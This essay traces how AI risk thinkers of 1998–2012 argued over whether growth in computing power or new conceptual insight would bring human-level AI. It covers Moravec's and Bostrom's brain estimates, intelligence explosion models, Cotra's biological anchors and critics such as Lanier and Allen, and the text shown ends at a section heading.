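# Hardware or Insight: How AI Risk Thinkers of the 2000s Argued about What Would Bring Human-Level AI

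## The question and the people who argued about it

Human-level AI means a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a skilled person can do. Between about 1998 and 2012, a small circle of researchers, philosophers and futurists, several of whom founded what became the field of AI safety, disagreed about what was holding it back. Those who made the hardware argument pointed to decades of steady growth in computing power, and expected human-level AI within a few decades of computers matching the processing power of the human brain. Others saw an insight bottleneck. They held that nobody yet understood intelligence well enough to program it, and that trends in computer chips could not be used to predict when someone would. The disagreement also mattered for safety, because how much time people would have to prepare, and how abruptly human-level AI would arrive, depended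 on who was right.

The question was hard to settle even after computers reached an estimated threshold. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, cited an estimate that matching the brain would take 100 trillion operations per second. In an October 2005 postscript, he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had exceeded that figure. He also wrote that general AI seemed to have had no dramatic breakthrough in recent years. A sceptic could conclude that hardware had never been the obstacle, while someone who thought it was could reply that the estimate was too low or that nobody had given AI researchers the machine to work with. Whether the episode showed anything depends on exactly what someone had claimed about hardware, and people often combined several claims.

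### Hardware, software and Moore's law

Hardware is the physical machine. Writers in this debate measured it in operations per second (ops), the number of elementary steps, such as adding two numbers, that it performs each second. Software is the set of instructions the machine follows. A computer a thousand times faster runs a payroll program a thousand times faster, but the results are no better. Some programs, however, produce better results when they can perform more steps. A chess program that looks further ahead, for example, finds stronger moves. Much of the dispute was about whether intelligence in general improves with more computation, as chess programs do, or only runs faster, as payroll programs do.

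Forecasts of hardware rested on Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the density of circuits on a microchip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years from then on. Later writers often quoted eighteen months, and often meant speed rather than density. Over ten years, computing power grows about a thousandfold if it doubles every twelve months, about a hundredfold if it doubles every eighteen months, and 32-fold if it doubles every two years. Bostrom proposed restating the law as exponential growth in the computing power that a fixed sum buys, after inflation. He also thought it had little predictive force beyond about fifteen years. Chip makers plan their products around the law, but no physical principle guarantees that they will keep up with it.

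### The circle and its arguments

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had been estimating the brain's processing power since the 1970s, and Bostrom's paper used his figure. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes all existing forecasts useless. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made charts of exponential growth widely known. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, worked in Oxford. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist of AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon did research there. Robin Hanson, an economist, was Yudkowsky's most persistent opponent.

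They argued mostly in writing, and in the late 1990s their main venue was the Extropians email list, for people who hoped technology would lift the limits on human life. In 1998 Hanson tried to get its members to examine Vinge's idea properly. As he recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment, among them Moravec, Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open debate followed. The tone of the list was quick and informal. When news of IBM's plans for the Blue Gene machine reached the list in December 1999, one subscriber worried that "the hardware is willing, but the software is weak". Bradbury (1999) replied in *Re: Blue Gene* that neural-network software already existed and that the design of computers was the real obstacle.

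In the following decade the argument moved to blogs, mainly Overcoming Bias, where Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote, and LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started in 2009. So much of the record consists of emails, posts and conference talks, which need careful dating. Yudkowsky later called everything he had produced up to 2002 "completely obsolete".

The AI these people knew was narrow. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and its Watson would win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Programs could transcribe speech, and experimental vans had steered themselves over long distances. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) estimated that the self-navigating vehicles then under development had about the brainpower of a guppy. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, did not look like the obvious way forward. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that the standard method of training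 them worked for up to a few thousand artificial neurons but scaled badly. In *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, McCluskey (1998) remarked that after half a century of research it was still hard to prove they had brought AI any closer. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, written after Watson's victory, still described computers as "far short of human intelligence".

### The intelligence explosion and the three schools

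The arrival date seemed so important because of an idea that the statistician I. J. Good had published in 1965. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the resulting rapid growth in machine intelligence an "intelligence explosion".

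In an early essay, Yudkowsky had combined this idea with Moore's law. He expected computers to match human processing power around 2035. Suppose such computers then take over the research that makes computers faster, and need two years to double their speed. At double speed, they do the next two years' worth of work in one year, the next in six months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or four years, after which computing power is, on paper, infinite.

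Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, called this the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, but objected that it did not fit history. In the model, the pace of chip improvement is proportional to the thinking devoted to it. Hanson pointed out that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time, and that nobody would expect twice as many chip researchers to halve it. Yudkowsky conceded that the scenario was not plausible as it stood, since nothing justified an endless run of eighteen-month doublings. He replied that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, and that it left out what he thought mattered most, improvement in the quality of thought and not just its speed.

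The exchange exposes two separate jobs that a hardware curve was doing. It dated the arrival of human-level AI, and it set the pace of what came afterwards. Good's idea needs neither. By 2007 Yudkowsky had made this point general. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, complained that people were mashing distinct theories together, and sorted them as follows:

- **Accelerating Change**, which he associated with Kurzweil. Technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. In the strong form it follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, from which a forecaster can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive.
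- **Event Horizon**, Vinge's thesis. Minds smarter than ours will make a future stranger than we can picture. In the strong form that future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting a superior mind would take a mind at least as good.
- **Intelligence Explosion**, the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Minds that can improve minds create a feedback loop. In the strong form the loop runs away to superintelligence, though not necessarily along a smooth curve.

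Of the three theses, only Accelerating Change depends on extrapolating a trend such as Moore's law. The other two describe what happens once smarter-than-human minds exist, not when they will arrive, so someone can accept either without an opinion about Moore's law. Yudkowsky added that the strong claims contradict one another. Anyone who extends today's Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099 is denying both that the future becomes unpredictable and that progress speeds up once machines do the research.

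A partisan devised the scheme, and real people don't fit it neatly. Vinge's thesis doesn't depend on a hardware trend, but Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and based the forecast "largely" on the steady progress of hardware. Still, the distinction between *what* would happen and *when* holds up. If the hardware argument had failed, there would still have been reason to worry about an intelligence explosion, but no date for it.

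### Three claims about hardware

The weakest claim about the arrival date is that enough hardware is *necessary*, so nobody can build human-level AI until computers reach some threshold of power. Bostrom used this to explain why AI had stagnated in the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers' machines had stayed at about a million ops, roughly an insect's level by his account, so even the cleverest programmers could not have succeeded. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, disagreed. Moravec recalled that McCarthy thought existing computers were already sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins" worth. Vinge mentioned a loophole he thought far-fetched, in which a weak computer runs a human-equivalent mind very slowly. If the necessity claim is true, it gives an earliest date for human-level AI but no latest date, because a civilisation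 could have enough hardware for centuries without building such an AI.

A forecast requires hardware *sufficiency*, the claim that once enough computing power exists, the software will follow without long delay. Nobody in this circle thought that a fast processor would start thinking unaided. Someone still has to write the program or set up a process that finds it, and the claim is about how long that takes. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, gave a version in which cheap processors with the power of a brain lead to human-level AI within thirty years, and he identified this as the step that critics usually attacked. Allowing thirty years makes the claim hard to refute in the lifetime of the person making it. A stricter version makes a better test. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* uses the point at which a brain's worth of computing costs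 $100 an hour. If hardware were all that mattered, AI should by then be replacing well-paid people.

An intermediate claim is that more hardware makes human-level AI *more likely each year*. Faster machines let researchers run more experiments and try methods that previously needed too much computing power, so they can achieve more with the same level of understanding. Someone can believe this and still think a hard conceptual problem remains. Sandberg, reporting on work with Shulman, found a weak but real link between hardware and performance in many domains, including chess and computer vision. A claim of this kind is hard to test because years without human-level AI are only weak evidence against it. Someone who puts the chance of human-level AI at 3% a year should expect a decade to pass without it, since the probability of that is 0.97^10, or about 74%.

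The supercomputer of 2005 proved very little about these claims. It was consistent with necessity, because hardware can be necessary for AI without AI arriving as soon as the hardware exists. It barely changed the yearly odds. It did count against an extreme form of sufficiency, on which the lowest brain estimate is right and AI appears as soon as a single machine reaches it, but Moravec had never held that view. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected AI research to wait for affordable machines, which he placed in the 2020s. The record refuted almost nothing that anyone had asserted, partly because the assertions were so loose.

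Few people held either pure position. Vinge relied on the hardware trend, but he expected the software to take many false starts and to arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. In September 1998 he ranked the outcomes he would bet on, and second was the one in which no singularity comes because people never learn to manage the complexity of software. Kurzweil, in Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), treated the hardware question as nearly settled and said that the controversy was now about algorithms, which he hoped to get by reverse-engineering the brain. Bostrom wanted advances in neuroscience as well as chips, and in 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. Even Yudkowsky, later a sharp critic of forecasts from Moore's law, told the Extropians list in 1998 that with computing power equal to one brain and the backing of a Manhattan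 Project he could build a transhuman intelligence within five years. McCarthy came nearest to a pure insight position, and Moravec to a pure hardware one. Moravec's *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* opens with the claim that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive.

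## The argument that brain-matching hardware would bring human-level AI

Shulman and Sandberg wanted to know what would follow if Moravec was wrong about computing power setting the pace, so they first had to state his argument in a form that someone could attack. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, attributed versions of it to Moravec, Vinge and Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of induction. It runs:

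1. Computer hardware will keep improving exponentially, and within several decades processing power greater than the human brain's will be cheap.
2. If such power were cheap, people would probably develop the software for human-level AI within two decades.
3. So there will probably be human-level AI before 2060.

Sandberg's own summary of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer*, gives different numbers. Cheap hardware arrives by about 2040, and the software takes up to thirty years. The summary also includes the premise that human-level AI leads to an intelligence explosion, which it places at 2070. The hardware date extrapolates a measured trend, but the allowance for software, whether twenty years or thirty, is a judgement.

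Even if each premise is probably true, it may not be probable that both are. Someone who gives the first premise 80% and the second 60% should put only 48% on both being true. The argument works for a person who is nearly certain about the hardware premise and puts the software premise well above 50%. Sandberg found the hardware premise "pretty plausible". Critics of the software premise included Jaron Lanier, Douglas Hofstadter and David Chalmers.

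### Counting the brain's operations

To say when computers will match the brain, someone has to put a number on the brain. Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists had a fair idea of what it does and roboticists had written programs that did something similar. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and it refreshes them about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes

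10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 ops.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec multiplied his retina estimate of 10^9 ops by 10^5 to get 10^14 ops, or 100 trillion, for the whole brain.

The estimate depends most on the last multiplication. Moravec scaled by volume, but he also estimated that the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would have given 10^12 ops, a hundredth of his figure. Both methods assume that the rest of the brain does the same sort of work as the edge-detecting tissue in the retina, and that someone can write equally efficient programs for it. At 10^14 ops, each neuron gets 1,000 instructions a second, which Moravec conceded is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He was counting on programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons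 does together, without modelling each one.

Moravec checked his figure for the brain against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would take about 3 × 10^12 operations per second to match Deep Blue at chess. That is a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the champion Deep Blue beat, could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. But Moravec had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the check could hardly have failed. A third or a three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible if Deep Blue had needed ten times more or ten times less computing power.

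Bostrom treated Moravec's figure as a lower bound and got an upper one by counting connections. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Signals cross a synapse about 100 times a second on average, and he assigned five bits of information to each signal:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10^17.

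Bostrom put the brain's processing power at 10^17 ops. By convention, his estimate counts each bit transmitted as one operation. It leaves out the chemical regulation of neurons, which he thought carried little information, and the exact timing of incoming signals, which he thought might add a factor of ten. He also set aside the suggestion that brains exploit quantum effects. The estimate may be too high because it assumes that the brain wastes no processing, although large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. Bostrom therefore thought the true value could not be much higher than 10^17 and might be much lower. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) reported four estimates based on working recreations of brain regions. They fell between 10^14 and 10^16, and he used the highest.

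Estimates of the brain's computing power differed by a factor of 1,000, but because computing power grows exponentially, that difference adds only ten to fifteen years to the forecast, depending on the doubling time. Bostrom extrapolated from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 ops. He calculated that supercomputers would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. He added that AI researchers might wait up to another decade for machines that powerful. Moravec's date, in the 2020s, was later because he also considered price. A robot makes economic sense only if it costs less than a person, so he asked when 10^14 ops would cost about $1,000.

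These dates also depend on the trend continuing. As evidence that it would, Moravec noted that engineers had wrongly predicted its end before. In the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip measured about three micrometres, experienced people in the industry wrote articles arguing that chips could not shrink much further. They cited overheating, stray radiation and wires too close together. Laboratories already had most of the solutions, and progress sped up. Similar articles appeared in 1996, and Moravec expected them to be wrong too. This is a reasonable induction, though it relies on a single industry's record.

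Bostrom saw a more awkward problem with the low estimate. It applies only if people already know how to replace a thousand neurons with a program that does the same job with less computation. Unless they can learn to build such modules without first building a whole brain, he wrote, the lower figure becomes achievable only after human-equivalent AI exists. The number of operations needed therefore depends on people's understanding as well as on the brain, and it falls as that understanding grows. A forecaster who picks 10^14 has assumed some of the insight that the second premise was supposed to provide.

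### Why the software was supposed to follow

No trend line supported the second premise. Its defenders argued from the history of AI and from biology.

Half a century of research had barely brought machines to the level of insects, and many veterans of the field expected human-level AI to take centuries. Moravec replied that AI had stood still for thirty of those years because researchers lacked powerful enough computers, an explanation Bostrom adopted. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS, a million instructions a second, because researchers spent less on machines as prices fell. In the 1960s a laboratory used machines costing millions of dollars. By the early 1980s many groups were buying $100,000 Vax computers, and a few years later individual researchers had $10,000 workstations, but all of these gave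 roughly 1 MIPS. After 1990 falling prices brought researchers more power, 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, and programs began to read print, transcribe speech and steer vans across the country.

He also suggested why more computing power helped. Programs that read printed text on 10 MIPS machines relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Programmers no longer had to work out every rule, because the machine was fast enough to try many settings and keep the ones that worked.

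On Moravec's estimate, a 1 MIPS machine would take more than three years to produce one second of human thought, so the failures of the 1970s are weak evidence of what researchers could do with faster machines. But even if slow hardware explains those failures, it doesn't follow that faster hardware would be enough for success. One reason for doubt, given in Sandberg's summary, is that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and computer science had twenty times as many people, yet machine intelligence had not improved on anything like that scale. Moravec could reply that AI programs saw almost none of that hardware growth before 1990, but this reply was weaker by 2010, after AI programs had run on increasingly powerful machines for two decades.

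Bostrom drew on neuroscience to argue that the cortex, the outer part of the brain that does most higher thinking, starts out close to general-purpose. If every human ability instead depended on its own inherited circuit, programmers would have an enormous number of designs to discover. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. After an early injury to the cortex, even a large one, other areas often take over. Cortical tissue also looks much the same across regions and species. Bostrom inferred that the brain may need as few as two or three learning rules, and that experience supplies most of the rest. He made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would know enough to copy the brain's method in about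 fifteen years, by 2012.

Bostrom listed some of the difficulties himself. When people lose the hippocampus, no other region takes over and they can no longer learn new facts. Whales and dolphins have larger cortices than people but no abstract language, so a large cortex is not enough. He supposed that relatively simple changes in a few parameters made the difference, partly because human brains had pulled ahead too quickly for evolution to have added much detailed design. Even if he was right, the premise is about how long the discovery takes, and his evidence concerned only how much there was to discover. Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism are short, but physicists needed most of a century of experiments to reach them.

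Later AI confirmed half of the argument. Today's systems acquire most of their abilities from data through a general learning procedure, but engineers built them without waiting for neuroscientists to discover the brain's own learning rules. They used backpropagation, the standard training method, which Bostrom had doubted partly because it is biologically unrealistic.

Kurzweil reached a similar conclusion by counting information. The brain grows from the genome, so the genome must contain its design. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters worth two bits each, or roughly 750 million bytes. Much of it is repetition, and Kurzweil put the compressed size at 30 to 100 million bytes, smaller than many commercial programs. Moravec had similarly observed that an insect's genome is large enough to specify the connections of its hundred thousand neurons, but the human genome is only about ten times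 larger and the human brain has 100 billion neurons. A rough calculation supports them. Picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so a complete wiring list for the 5 × 10^14 synapses in Bostrom's count would need nearly 2 × 10^16 bits, about three million times what the genome holds. Genes must therefore encode rules for growing the connections rather than a list of them, and learning must supply much of the rest.

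It does not follow that the brain is easy to program. The biologist P. Z. Myers tried twice in 2010 to explain why. In the first piece, which Gizmodo reposted as *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, he objected that a brain emerges from interactions among billions of cells in the developing embryo, and that biologists understand only a tiny fraction of these interactions. Anyone who starts from the DNA must also simulate that development. In the second, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, he compared Kurzweil's inference to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that operating systems and computer games must contain very little information. He pointed out that a perfect emulator of the chip would not include the games.

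The first objection would defeat a plan to compute a brain from its DNA, but Kurzweil expected researchers to study the finished organ, work out the principles of its several hundred regions within about twenty years, and put those principles into software. Myers's comparison with the processor is a stronger objection. A genome is a short description only for a cell that can already read it, much as a program can be short because it relies on a machine and an operating system. A short description can also be extremely hard to find. There are 2^400,000,000 different files of 50 million bytes, and Kurzweil's bound implies only that at least one of them, correctly interpreted, would be enough.

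Solomonoff's version is the oldest of the group and fits it least well, because he thought the arrival of human-level AI depended on insight rather than hardware. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) guessed that hardware with the computing power of a brain cost about $10 million and that the price would halve every four years, reaching about $300,000 after twenty years. But he based his date for human-level AI on when a general theory of problem solving would be found. He called this theory "the most critical bottleneck" and placed it anywhere from one to fifty years away, with two to twenty-five much more likely. After that he allowed five to ten years for machines that could improve themselves and read English, and a few more for human-level ability in several fields. The total runs from about 1994 to the late 2040s, and nearly all of that range comes from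 uncertainty about the theory.

His hardware curve does its work afterwards. Once machines can do computer science, they join the people who make computing cheaper. Let c be the size of the combined research community, with the human one counting as 1. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on artificial researchers:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c, where A = (ln 2)/4

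In the first equation, spending adds researchers, and adds them faster as computing gets cheaper. In the second, the price of computing halves every four years when c is 1 and every two years when c is 2. Together, the equations make c reach infinity in a finite time, which is about eleven years if the annual budget would buy the equivalent of a tenth of the human community at the starting price. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and predicted only growth of at least a hundredfold. The historical record that Hanson cited against Yudkowsky's later version of the argument also counts against Solomonoff's.

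### Allen's complexity brake

The best-known attack on the second premise is a 2011 article in *MIT Technology Review* by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* reconstructs their argument step by step. To get the software for human-level AI by 2045, the year of Kurzweil's singularity, people would have to understand the brain in detail, duplicate one, or create something equivalent from scratch. Duplicating a brain would also require understanding it, because even a good scan does not reveal how the parts behave. That understanding was growing far too slowly. Neuroscience had advanced through irregular discoveries, such as the brain's plasticity, with no sign of exponential acceleration.

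Allen and Greaves added a reason to expect worse, which they called the "complexity brake". They argued that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated. Their main example was the brain. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they wrote that evolution had precisely shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors.

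Kurzweil replied in the same magazine with his genome argument. If every structure in the brain had a separate design, the designs would need far more information than the genome can hold. The brain must therefore repeat a limited number of patterns many times, so working out one pattern explains a great deal of brain tissue.

This is a good answer to the sentence about structures, but it barely addresses the brake, which concerns how hard it is to discover things and would apply even if the answer turned out to be short. Allen and Greaves had not shown, however, that the brake would hold until 2045. AI Impacts objected that qualitative claims about slow progress and a long way to go can't establish whether research will reach a given point by a given date, and that people with at least as much expertise disagreed. The article's argument also required every route to human-level AI to be closed.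 It has held up worst on AI research itself, where Allen and Greaves saw no exponential improvement and expected the brake to apply too. The large advances since then came from AI research and owed little to any detailed account of the brain.

### After supercomputers passed the lower estimate

Bostrom later added postscripts to his paper. In August 2000 he wrote that hardware was slightly ahead of schedule, because IBM expected to finish a Blue Gene machine of more than 10^15 ops around 2005. He noted that software progress was harder to quantify. The machine that passed Moravec's estimate in 2005 reached 2.6 × 10^14 ops, about a quarter of IBM's original target, but it arrived within Bostrom's window of 2004 to 2008. By then, Moravec's estimate had gained some support from researchers who had reproduced the early stages of hearing and arrived at the same figure of 10^14 ops for the whole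 brain.

The 2005 postscript also shows how widely estimates of the threshold could vary. Blue Brain, a project of IBM and a Swiss institute, planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in close biological detail on a machine of about 2.3 × 10^13 ops. Bostrom scaled this up to about 2 × 10^19 ops for an entire brain. Using his original count of 10^11 neurons would make the figure ten times higher. So in 2005 a person could think the hardware was ready or nearly 100,000 times too slow, depending on how much biological detail they thought a mind requires.

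In March 2008 he still saw no major breakthrough, and he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. He explained that he had argued for an early date but had never denied that someone could argue against it. Even a 30% or 40% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would be startling, and he continued to ask readers to take the possibility seriously.

None of this refuted the first premise, and the later hardware dates also held up. The Summit supercomputer in Tennessee passed 10^17 operations a second in 2018, within the range of dates Bostrom gave for the upper estimate. By 2022, graphics cards sold for under $2,000 came close to 10^14, roughly what Moravec had expected of the 2020s, though a graphics card's operations are not quite the same unit as his instructions. The second premise had not failed by 2008 either, because Bostrom had allowed up to ten years for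 AI researchers to get access to brain-matching machines, and the waiting period in Shulman and Sandberg's version begins only when such machines are cheap.

The timetable for neuroscience did fail. By 2012, neuroscience had not produced an account of the brain's learning rules and initial wiring that anyone could turn into a general AI. This counts against the route to the software that Bostrom had thought most promising, and against confident predictions of when that route would succeed. It does not count against the view that the software would come from elsewhere.

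### Biological anchors

Moravec and Bostrom estimated the computation needed to run a mind, but Moravec had noticed that teaching one would take more. He imagined factories where supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, would work through the training examples and copy the results into every robot. The most elaborate later version of the argument starts from the computation needed for training. It appears in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated in 2020. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra asked how much training compute, the total computation used to train a model, such a system would need, and when someone would be able and willing to pay for it.

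An anchor is a biological quantity used to estimate the unknown amount of computation that training would need. The smallest is the computation a human brain performs while growing up. At 10^15 operations a second for 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, the total is 10^24. The largest is the computation performed by the nervous systems of all our evolutionary ancestors, about 10^41 operations. For the anchors in between, Cotra used the size of the brain or the genome to estimate the size of the model, and the behaviour of existing neural networks to estimate how much training a model that large would need. She divided her probability among the anchors, projected cheaper hardware, bigger budgets and steady algorithmic progress, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

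This repairs a weakness in the older argument, which allowed twenty or thirty years for somebody to write the software but didn't explain how they would do it. Cotra's procedure was to train a much larger model with an existing method. She accounted for new ideas by lowering the computation required by a certain percentage each year. Training runs have already reached her smallest anchor without producing human-level AI, just as computers reached Moravec's estimate without producing it. Google reported using about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train PaLM, its large language model of 2022. Cotra had given that anchor little weight, so this did not refute her forecast.

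In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, published in December 2021, Yudkowsky objected to forecasting AI from the brain's computing power, and Moravec's forecasts were among his examples. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses puts no useful limit on what a computer needs. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with that much power. How much computation AI requires depends on what its designers know, and a new idea may replace the method an estimate assumes. He was also suspicious of a median that lay thirty years ahead. Vinge's 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, had already acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's gibe about AI enthusiasts and their thirty-year forecasts. Yudkowsky suspected that 2050 was too late an estimate.

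Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, answered that he read the report as a loose upper bound on the arrival date. If known methods could produce transformative AI at a price someone will eventually pay, a better idea can only bring the date forward. The defence is sound if known methods would work at some price, but believers in the insight bottleneck deny that they would. Cotra later moved towards Yudkowsky's view on the date, though not on the method. In August 2022 she brought her median forward to about 2040, partly because she had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative.

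## The argument that new insight was the bottleneck

People who thought new insight was the bottleneck believed that, even with unlimited computing power, researchers in 2000 would have had no program that could become as capable as a person.

### Grind and insight

Late in the period, Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute stated the distinction most clearly, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They separated predictions that AI will come from "grind", a great deal of work and money, from predictions that it needs insights, new and unexpected ideas that open up the field.

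An insight in this sense is an idea that nobody has had yet, and without which more work on existing methods would fail. Engineering, collecting data and tuning a program's settings count as grind, however hard they are, because the people doing them know what they are trying to build and can judge roughly how much work is left. Deep Blue was mostly grind, since the idea of searching through possible moves and scoring the resulting positions was nearly fifty years old when the machine beat Kasparov. IBM's engineers added special chips, a carefully adjusted scoring formula and years of testing. People who believed insight was the bottleneck thought that nobody yet had an idea for general intelligence that only needed better execution.

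People are fairly good at predicting how long grind will take. Managers often estimate a project's length well if they are not working on it themselves. Release dates for video games, which take a lot of creative work, are often optimistic but rarely absurd. Armstrong and Sotala treated Moore's law as the extreme case, in which the efforts of many engineers average out to a smooth curve. New insights are harder to predict. Mathematicians seldom forecast when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Its age suggests that a proof is not imminent, but people can say little else about when one will come. Mathematicians can at least write down what they need to prove, while AI forecasters were in a worse position because nobody could say which idea AI was missing.

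In *How We're Predicting AI*, a talk at the Singularity Institute's annual conference, Armstrong (2012) complained that many forecasters were predicting insight while pretending to predict grind. They extrapolated the trend in chips, which is reasonable, and then assumed that AI would follow. When an audience member asked about people who forecast narrower abilities, Armstrong replied that someone who correctly predicted speech recognition, translation and route planning would still have to show that such modules can be combined into a general AI.

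One of the few exceptions he and Sotala allowed was whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular scanned brain on a computer. Its advocates had broken the work into scanning, modelling and running the model, and had argued that each step needs only sustained effort, not new insight.

### The critics of hardware forecasts

In *One Half a Manifesto*, published on the website Edge in 2000, the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier attacked the expectation that faster chips would bring superintelligent machines. His evidence came from ordinary software. As processors get faster and memory gets cheaper, he wrote, programs become slower and more bloated until they use up whatever is available, a pattern he called a "reverse Moore's Law". He asked whether programs become unwieldy only because programmers make mistakes, or because large programs are unwieldy by nature.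 He saw no evidence that Moore's law was steep enough to overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". In a postscript the same year, he denied that such achievements were inexorably speeding up.

Molloy (2000) criticized Lanier's argument on the Extropians' email list, asking who would disagree that software had failed to keep up with hardware and complaining that Lanier had neglected the surge of work in robotics laboratories. Lanier's evidence was also too weak for his conclusion. Office programs grow bloated partly because companies use inexpensive computing power to add features and speed up development. That bloat is little evidence of what a program designed to exploit the same power could do. Lanier conceded that speech recognition and translation, the examples closest to AI, had improved. His argument is strongest against anyone who expects human-level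 AI to be an enormous program written by hand, and weaker against Moravec, who expected programs to learn much of what they needed.

Vinge thought a lack of insight could prevent the singularity, but he did not expect it to. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk at the Long Now Foundation, Vinge (2007) said that a plausible explanation for a failed singularity was that people never figure out how to "do the software". He called this future, in which software keeps falling short of hardware, the "Age of Failed Dreams" (Long Now Foundation, 2007). He offered it as a scenario for planners and said he still regarded the singularity as the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) repeated that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

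Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had a more personal reason for expecting a long wait. In a 2008 interview he said that thirty years of slow progress in AI had not disappointed him at all, because success within a few decades would have made him fear that human minds were not deep. He supposed that AI would succeed eventually and was glad that this was a long way off. His remarks explain his hopes better than they explain why the problem is hard. Depth could mean that intelligence rests on many undiscovered principles, but he would need an independent reason to think so, since a mind can seem deep to its owner and still run on a few simple rules.

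In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) wrote that the history of AI research suggested that the biggest bottleneck was software, because researchers had to find the right algorithms and nobody had come close. He therefore thought that hardware trends were a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. He would be surprised to see it within three decades, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He also argued that AI was achievable, in a way that needs no theory of intelligence. If the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and a good enough emulation would be an AI.

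The Singularity Institute took a similar position that year. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight", not a hardware problem that Moore's law would solve. They said the predominant view in the field was that software was the bottleneck, but cited no survey. They could not be sure that human-level AI would arrive in the next few decades, but they could not rule out unforeseen advances either.

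### How Yudkowsky's view moved

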